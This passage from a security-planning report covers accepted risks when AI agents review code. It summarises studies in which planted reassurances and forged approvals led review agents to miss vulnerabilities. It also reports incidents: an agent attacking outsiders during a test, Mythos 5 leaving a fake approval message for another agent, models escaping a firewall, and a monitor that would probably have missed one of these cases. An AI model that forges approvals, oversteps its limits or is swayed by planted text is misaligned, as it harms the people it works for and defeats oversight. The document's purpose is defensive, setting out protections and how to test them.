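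The company can at least write a rule that doesn't depend on who the agent thinks is real: "Do not contact or attack anyone outside the company, even if you think they are part of the test." Nobody has tested this rule, and the 3 runs in 25 suggest that no wording will be enough.

### Reassuring words and missed vulnerabilities

A reviewing agent can also receive an exclusion that nobody with authority wrote. Several 2026 studies kept the code the same and changed the text around it to measure how easily such exclusions mislead agents.

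Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files. Each model saw every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. When the prompt included a firm claim that a file was free of the relevant flaw, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The other four models' rates fell by between 16 and 60 percentage points.

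The high starting rates overstate how well the models detected bugs. Under the neutral prompt, the models also flagged between 68% and 97% of the repaired files, although some of those did contain other bugs. Much of the reassurance's effect was therefore on how readily the models flagged files.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with eight models and three programming languages. The study tested reassuring and alarming versions of three cues: the reputation of the code's author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier analysis. Its measure of how far the verdicts shifted averaged 18.4% for the author, 33.2% for the wording and 23.5% for the earlier result. The earlier result matters most for exclusions, because a note that somebody has already checked the code resembles a recorded decision. The cues changed how readily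 the models flagged code but did not improve their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

A forged approval is even closer to a forged acceptance. In *SEVRA-BENCH* by Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), eight review agents had to approve or reject 1,062 proposed changes, each of which put a known vulnerability back into a real project. The descriptions used 15 kinds of persuasion, and the agents were not specifically told to look for security problems. False claims that somebody had already approved the change were among the most effective. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the proposals that made this claim, while agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most of them. Even GLM-5 did worse on these proposals than on any other kind. Of the changes it wrongly approved, it had rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different description.

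The test set kept only changes that at least one of two weaker agents had approved, so those two agents' scores were bound to look poor. The comparison between stories is more reliable, and it shows that agents caught claims they could check against the code, such as a mention of new tests that weren't there, more often than claims about a discussion held elsewhere. An accepted risk is usually a claim about such a discussion, since people made the decision in a meeting.

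The results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, though it used only 100 samples. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that crude reassurance failed against two commercial review tools and sometimes aroused suspicion. In one case, a project's written rules on database security helped a tool catch the change, which supports keeping such documents in the repository. But more carefully prepared text got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past the same tools.

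### Forged acceptances

Prompt injection means planting text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A forged acceptance can work this way, but it doesn't have to contain an instruction. A comment beside leaking code might state that Helen Marsh accepted the risk in October. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the agent could miss the comment because it reads like ordinary record-keeping. Labels that mark who vouches for each statement, such as Apache Magpie's, don't help if the forger can type the label too.

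In AISI's incident, the AI model Mythos 5 left a fake automated message for the next agent to read, stating that the malicious change had already been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the diagram from the technical report that shows this.

A forger might also alter a genuine entry, which is harder to spot than adding a new one. Changing the expiry year or deleting "backups of the key" from the list of what remains in scope can look like routine cleanup. Someone other than the author should therefore review every change to the threat-model file, however small.

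### Defences, and which of them anyone has tested

Telling the model to be careful has worked poorly. Instructions to ignore the surrounding context did not stop the attack that Shahriar and colleagues built. The company has better options, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Defence | What the company would do | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept exclusions only from reviewed files or the operator | Load accepted risks from the approved version of the threat-model file. Nothing in a comment, report or proposed change can create or alter one. | Not directly. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a related defence, deleting the text that came with a change, and it restored detection in every affected case. |
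| Judge the code before reading the claims about it | Have one agent examine the code without comments or descriptions, and another compare its findings with the exclusions. | Partly. *Trusting the Tool* reports an experiment in which separating code from comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. |
| Look up each claimed approval | Search the index of accepted risks for the entry that a comment cites. | No. Melo and colleagues recommend checking claims separately but didn't try it. |
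| Check the signature and expiry date | Have an ordinary program verify both before an agent sees the entry. | Not in these studies, although checking a digital signature is routine for software. |
| Enforce critical limits outside the model | Let the testing agent's network reach only the permitted addresses, and give the maintenance agent an account that can't turn off encryption. | Anthropic and AISI have adopted such limits, but neither has published a controlled comparison. |
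| Send signs of the excluded attacker to a named person | Give every agent the duty engineer's phone number. | No. |

In their test, Alexopoulos and colleagues sometimes had to delete the commit message (the author's note stored with the change) and the comments as well as the description of the change. The agent then loses some useful information, since honest authors explain their work there too. The company can restore the explanations once the agent has recorded its first verdict, and have a person review any case where the verdict changes.

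A digital signature would show that Marsh approved the exact text and that nobody has edited it since, but not that she was right. She should sign with her own key, kept where neither the agents nor the signing server can reach it. Otherwise, a thief who took over that server could also approve new exclusions.

Limits outside the model matter most where a single mistake would hurt someone else. A firewall that blocks the agent's access to the operator's door system works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. The firewall can still fail, as OpenAI found when its models escaped through an unknown flaw, so the agent also needs monitoring.

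That monitor should compare the agent's actions with the list of permitted addresses instead of relying on the agent's account of them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the July incidents, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

The duty engineer needs a deputy, since an attacker may well strike on a holiday, when the engineer may be away. Both should work for the company and not for the data centre's operator. Accepted risk 7 covers attacks through a bribed technician, so if the agent reported a break-in to the operator's staff, it could be alerting the person who carried it out.

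## Reviewing an accepted risk and withdrawing it

Helen Marsh's acceptance of the risk to the signing key runs for a year from 1 December 2026, but the facts behind it could change at any time. An acceptance becomes outdated when the attack gets cheaper, the asset becomes more valuable, the attacker's motives change, a defence becomes affordable, or an assumption fails. For each of these changes, the company needs an observable sign and a condition that triggers a new decision.

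| What changes | Sign the company could see | Reopening condition |
|---|---|---|
| The attack gets cheaper | A conference paper, a kit for sale, or an AI model that does a specialist's work | A published method or kit brings the attack below 25 points |
| The asset becomes more valuable | The sales team signs a hospital group | The estimated total loss passes $2.5 billion |
| The attacker's motives change | War, sanctions, or thefts from similar companies | A government warns that agencies are stealing signing keys, or the country where the server stands enters an armed conflict |
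| A defence becomes affordable | A lower quote, or large customers who offer to share the cost | The company's share of the cost of a guarded room falls below $200,000 a year |
| An assumption fails | The door records show a visit that nobody booked | Any such visit, or a change of data centre or operator |

Marsh's signed entry covers most of this but has no condition for a cheaper defence, even though cost was her reason for accepting the risk. Its condition about new customers is also vague. People could disagree about whether a loss is "well above $2 billion", so an exact figure is better.

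Somebody has to look for each sign. A salesperson will hear about the hospital group months before the security staff do, and may not know that it matters. The company can also test some of its assumptions. AISI, for example, spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its own research platform for faulty settings, and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

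In its assessment *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

### The December 2026 cyber range result

On the day Marsh signed, AISI published strong evidence that one kind of attack now took far fewer resources. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI model must break into without human help. AISI had deliberately left a way into an earlier range, but not into Zero Energy. The network also had a threat model and a security design review, according to the technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

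OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence, but even that would be alarming at this price.

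The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

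Many plans exclude attackers who can build a new attack chain, a series of steps that each make the next one possible, on the assumption that only states have the skill. Anthropic's 2025 security standard, for example, excluded about ten non-state groups partly on the basis of a similar ability. A plan might also have assumed that this work needed RAND's fourth tier of attacker, with 100 people and up to $10 million. AISI's models did it for $168, carrying out original research and building their own tools. An attack on a real company would cost more, because the $168 doesn't cover getting hold of such a model or avoiding detection. But a company can no longer justify the exclusion by assuming that only a state could do this, so it needs another reason to keep it, such as evidence that its staff would catch the intruder.

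OpenAI gives the public a version with safeguards, so a criminal can't just rent what AISI tested. That obstacle may not last. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with leading closed ones in about four months by one measure and seven by another. If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. One past delay is a weak basis for a forecast, but it suggests that an exclusion based on attackers' software skills needs a review every three or four months, because a yearly review could come half a year too late.

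In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. The figures don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, some using cheap open models or illegally resold access. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses.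 For most organisations, the accepted risks to review first are therefore the old, familiar ones, such as a server that was never updated.

After the AISI result, the NCSC warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC also told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The software company should do both, because it promises to stop every remote attack on its signing key and the AISI result makes that promise harder to keep.

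### Why the result says less about physical access

AISI's models worked entirely over a network, so they didn't have to get past a guard, open a cabinet or fit a device to a memory module. Of the factors that earn points under the Common Criteria, AI could plausibly reduce the time and expertise needed for a physical attack, but somebody would still need equipment and access to the hardware.

Suppose AI help cut five months' work to one and let a proficient engineer replace several experts. The state laboratory's attack on a security module would fall from 41 points to 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 25, which is only just out of scope. The company's text for its agents gives a 31-point attack on the server as its example of something out of scope. With the same help, that attack would fall to 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 15 and come back into scope. AISI's test provides no evidence that this has happened, but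 Marsh should ask a hardware specialist about it before the year is out. (Devices that read a server's memory bus have become cheaper without any help from AI.)

AI could also help an agency find a technician to bribe and persuade them to accept. But cheap remote attacks may give an agency less reason to enter the building. The chance of a physical theft could rise or fall, so this result alone gives the company no good reason to change its estimate of one in 2,000.

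### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran attacked commercial data centres far more directly than Marsh's entry describes, sending drones against American sites in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for finishing the repairs. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some of the data is permanently lost.

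Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Because Iran is a party to the war, its claim deserves less weight than Amazon's own advice to its customers.

Civilian security plans rarely cover this kind of attack. When they mention a state with physical access, the threat is usually a spy who wants to copy something secretly. Marsh's entry is typical: it covers theft of the key but not destruction of the server. If the company had rented its cabinet in Bahrain, a drone could have left it unable to sign updates, even though nobody at the company had accepted that risk. The American nuclear rule at least explicitly leaves enemy attacks to the armed forces. In the Gulf, the armed forces didn't stop every drone, and Amazon's customers bore part of the loss.

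The strikes also expose a weakness in reopening conditions. Iran had drones long before March, but its motive changed. A company that had listed "war in the region" as a condition would have had about a day to meet, decide and move its data. A company has to prepare for threats that can arrive this quickly while they still seem unlikely. The software company could keep a backup of the key in another country and practise signing with it. But the backup could also be stolen, and accepted risk 7 doesn't cover backups, so the company would have to protect it too.

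### The review meeting

The company's entry expires on 30 November 2027, but the review should start in September because a guarded room takes months to arrange. If the company waits until the last week of November to meet, its only practical choice will be to renew the entry.

Marsh has to attend because she answers for the risk, but somebody else should chair so that she isn't reviewing her own work. The meeting also needs the engineer who runs the signing server, someone from finance, and someone who deals with the largest customers. Those customers could also send a representative. Before the meeting, an outsider who hasn't seen the old figures should write a new estimate of the chance of theft.

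They should reread the original signed entry, because a summary may have lost the $2 billion. They also need

- the findings that agents and engineers closed under the entry in the past year
- the operator's door records, and the contract that promises them
- security notices from the makers of the server and its processor
- the company's advertisements and the statement it gave customers.

Many closed findings about the same weakness may mean that the attack is getting easier, while a lack of findings possibly means that nobody has looked.

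The chair should then ask whether Marsh would sign the entry today if it didn't already exist. The people who want to keep the exclusion then have to justify it, and if they can't give a reason that is still true, the exclusion ends.

If nobody holds the meeting, the entry lapses and the decision passes to the board. The agents will then start reporting every weakness they had been closing, and an engineer may want to renew the entry just to stop the reports. Only Marsh should be able to renew it, and she shouldn't backdate her signature. If she signs on 14 December, the record should show that nobody had accepted the risk for the previous two weeks.

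### Redoing the decision after one change

Suppose nothing changes except that on 11 January 2027 a firm starts selling a $900 kit, with full instructions, for reading keys from the memory of this model of server. Someone with ordinary computer skills could carry out the attack within two weeks, so it scores 10 points.

The kit meets a reopening condition, so Marsh's acceptance of the risk ends that day. The company stops automatic signing and removes the key from the server. Until it has a better arrangement, two employees sign urgent fixes by hand on an offline computer in a locked room, and customers wait longer for everything else.

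The company then estimates a 0.5% chance per year that someone will use the kit on its server, ten times its estimate for the agency. Criminals would probably demand money rather than shut down hospitals, so it estimates the total loss at $100 million, including $4 million of its own. It gets a quote of $60,000 a year for a hardware security module and a system that requires a second employee to approve every signature on a separate device. The module keeps the key out of the server's memory, where the kit searches for it. Without the second approval, a thief who controlled the server could still have the module sign malicious updates. The company estimates that the two measures together would stop 90% of thefts with the kit. All these figures are invented.

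| | Company's losses only | Customers' losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Module and second approval: saved each year | $18,000 | $450,000 |
| Module and second approval: cost each year | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Guarded room as well: further saving each year | $3,200 | $840,000 |
| Guarded room as well: further cost each year | $600,000 | $600,000 |

If the company counts only its own losses, even the module isn't worth buying. But it has told its customers that the only attackers it doesn't defend against are those with the resources of a state agency. A burglar with a $900 kit doesn't have those resources, so the company has to buy the module or withdraw the promise. Customers who learn that a burglar could sign their updates may well switch to a competitor, and the $4 million only partly includes that loss.

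With customers' losses included, the guarded room would now save slightly more than the $800,000 a year estimated in December, even if the module did nothing to slow the agency. The kit has barely changed the case for the room, which the company still can't afford. So the company buys the module, and Marsh signs a new acceptance, number 12, for attacks on the module and server that still score 25 points or more. An attack that becomes cheap may need only a much cheaper defence than the one the company turned down.

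The company also creates a new key inside the module. Somebody may have used the method to copy the old key before the method went on sale, and moving the old key into the module would not stop them from using the copy.

### Removing the old exclusion from every copy

An agent that still has the old text could match a report about the kit to the 31-point example, cite accepted risk 7 and wrongly close the report. The company has to find every place where the old exclusion still appears.

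| Where it survives | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The threat-model file | Marks accepted risk 7 as withdrawn, with the date and a link to number 12. If it deleted the entry, an agent that met the number in an old comment couldn't tell whether anyone had ever approved it. |
| Agents already at work | Ends their sessions and starts new ones, because a summary of earlier work can carry the old rule forward. |
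| Operators' instructions and scanner ignore lists | Searches them for the number and for phrases such as "physical attack", since somebody may have copied the rule without its number. |
| Other branches and copies of the code | Updates the ones in use and blocks agents from the rest. |
| Closed findings | Reopens each one that cites accepted risk 7 and checks it against the new entry. |
| Customers and outside researchers | Publishes a dated notice and writes to customers directly. It can't force anyone to discard an old copy. |

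The company should then retest every agent with two new invented findings, one about the kit and one about a months-long laboratory attack on the module. Each agent should report the first and cite accepted risk 12 for the second. If an agent cites risk 7 for either, it is still using an old copy.

For the next withdrawal, the company could make old copies expire automatically. An ordinary program would check the official list each morning and give agents only the entries still in force. If the program couldn't reach the list, the agents would treat every attack as in scope for the day. This would produce some needless reports, but no agent that the program supplied and restarted each morning could keep a stale exclusion for more than a day.

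### When the excluded attack happens

An agency may still copy the key without the company noticing. The company would be more likely to detect the theft if it kept a public list, on a separate system, of every update it had signed, and customers' computers refused any update that wasn't on it. A thief would then have to get a malicious update onto the list, where the company could spot it. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise advises organisations to review their defences and make sure they can detect and contain malicious activity.

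The company owes a warning to everyone whose computer trusts the key, including former customers who still run the software. It could send this:

> Somebody may have copied the key that proves our updates are genuine. Please don't install anything from us until we contact you again. The last date on which we know the key was safe is 3 March. If you have installed an update since then, check it against the list on our website and disconnect the computer if the update isn't there. By Friday we will tell you what we have found, even if it is very little.

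The warning doesn't mention that the attack was out of scope, because on the first day that would sound like an excuse. If customers ask about it later, the company should answer honestly. The company's incident plan should already list the deadlines for notifying regulators in each country where it sells software.

Recovery has to be thorough, because the next attacker can use whatever a partial repair leaves behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against a target. The company should therefore replace the server and the module rather than clean them, and examine every update since 3 March. It should also create a new key rather than restore the old one from a backup, because the thief has the old key.

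The theft also changes the estimate that led Marsh to accept the risk. Take the earlier figures of 0.05% a year, or 1% if the company's reasoning was flawed, with a 5% chance of a flaw. If a theft then occurs in the first year, the chance that the reasoning was flawed becomes

(0.05 × 1%) / (0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05%) ≈ 51%.

The combined yearly chance of another theft rises to about 0.54%, or one in 186. At that rate, counting customers' losses, the guarded room would save about $8.6 million a year at a cost of $600,000. The board would need a much better reason than a tight budget to let Marsh accept the risk again.
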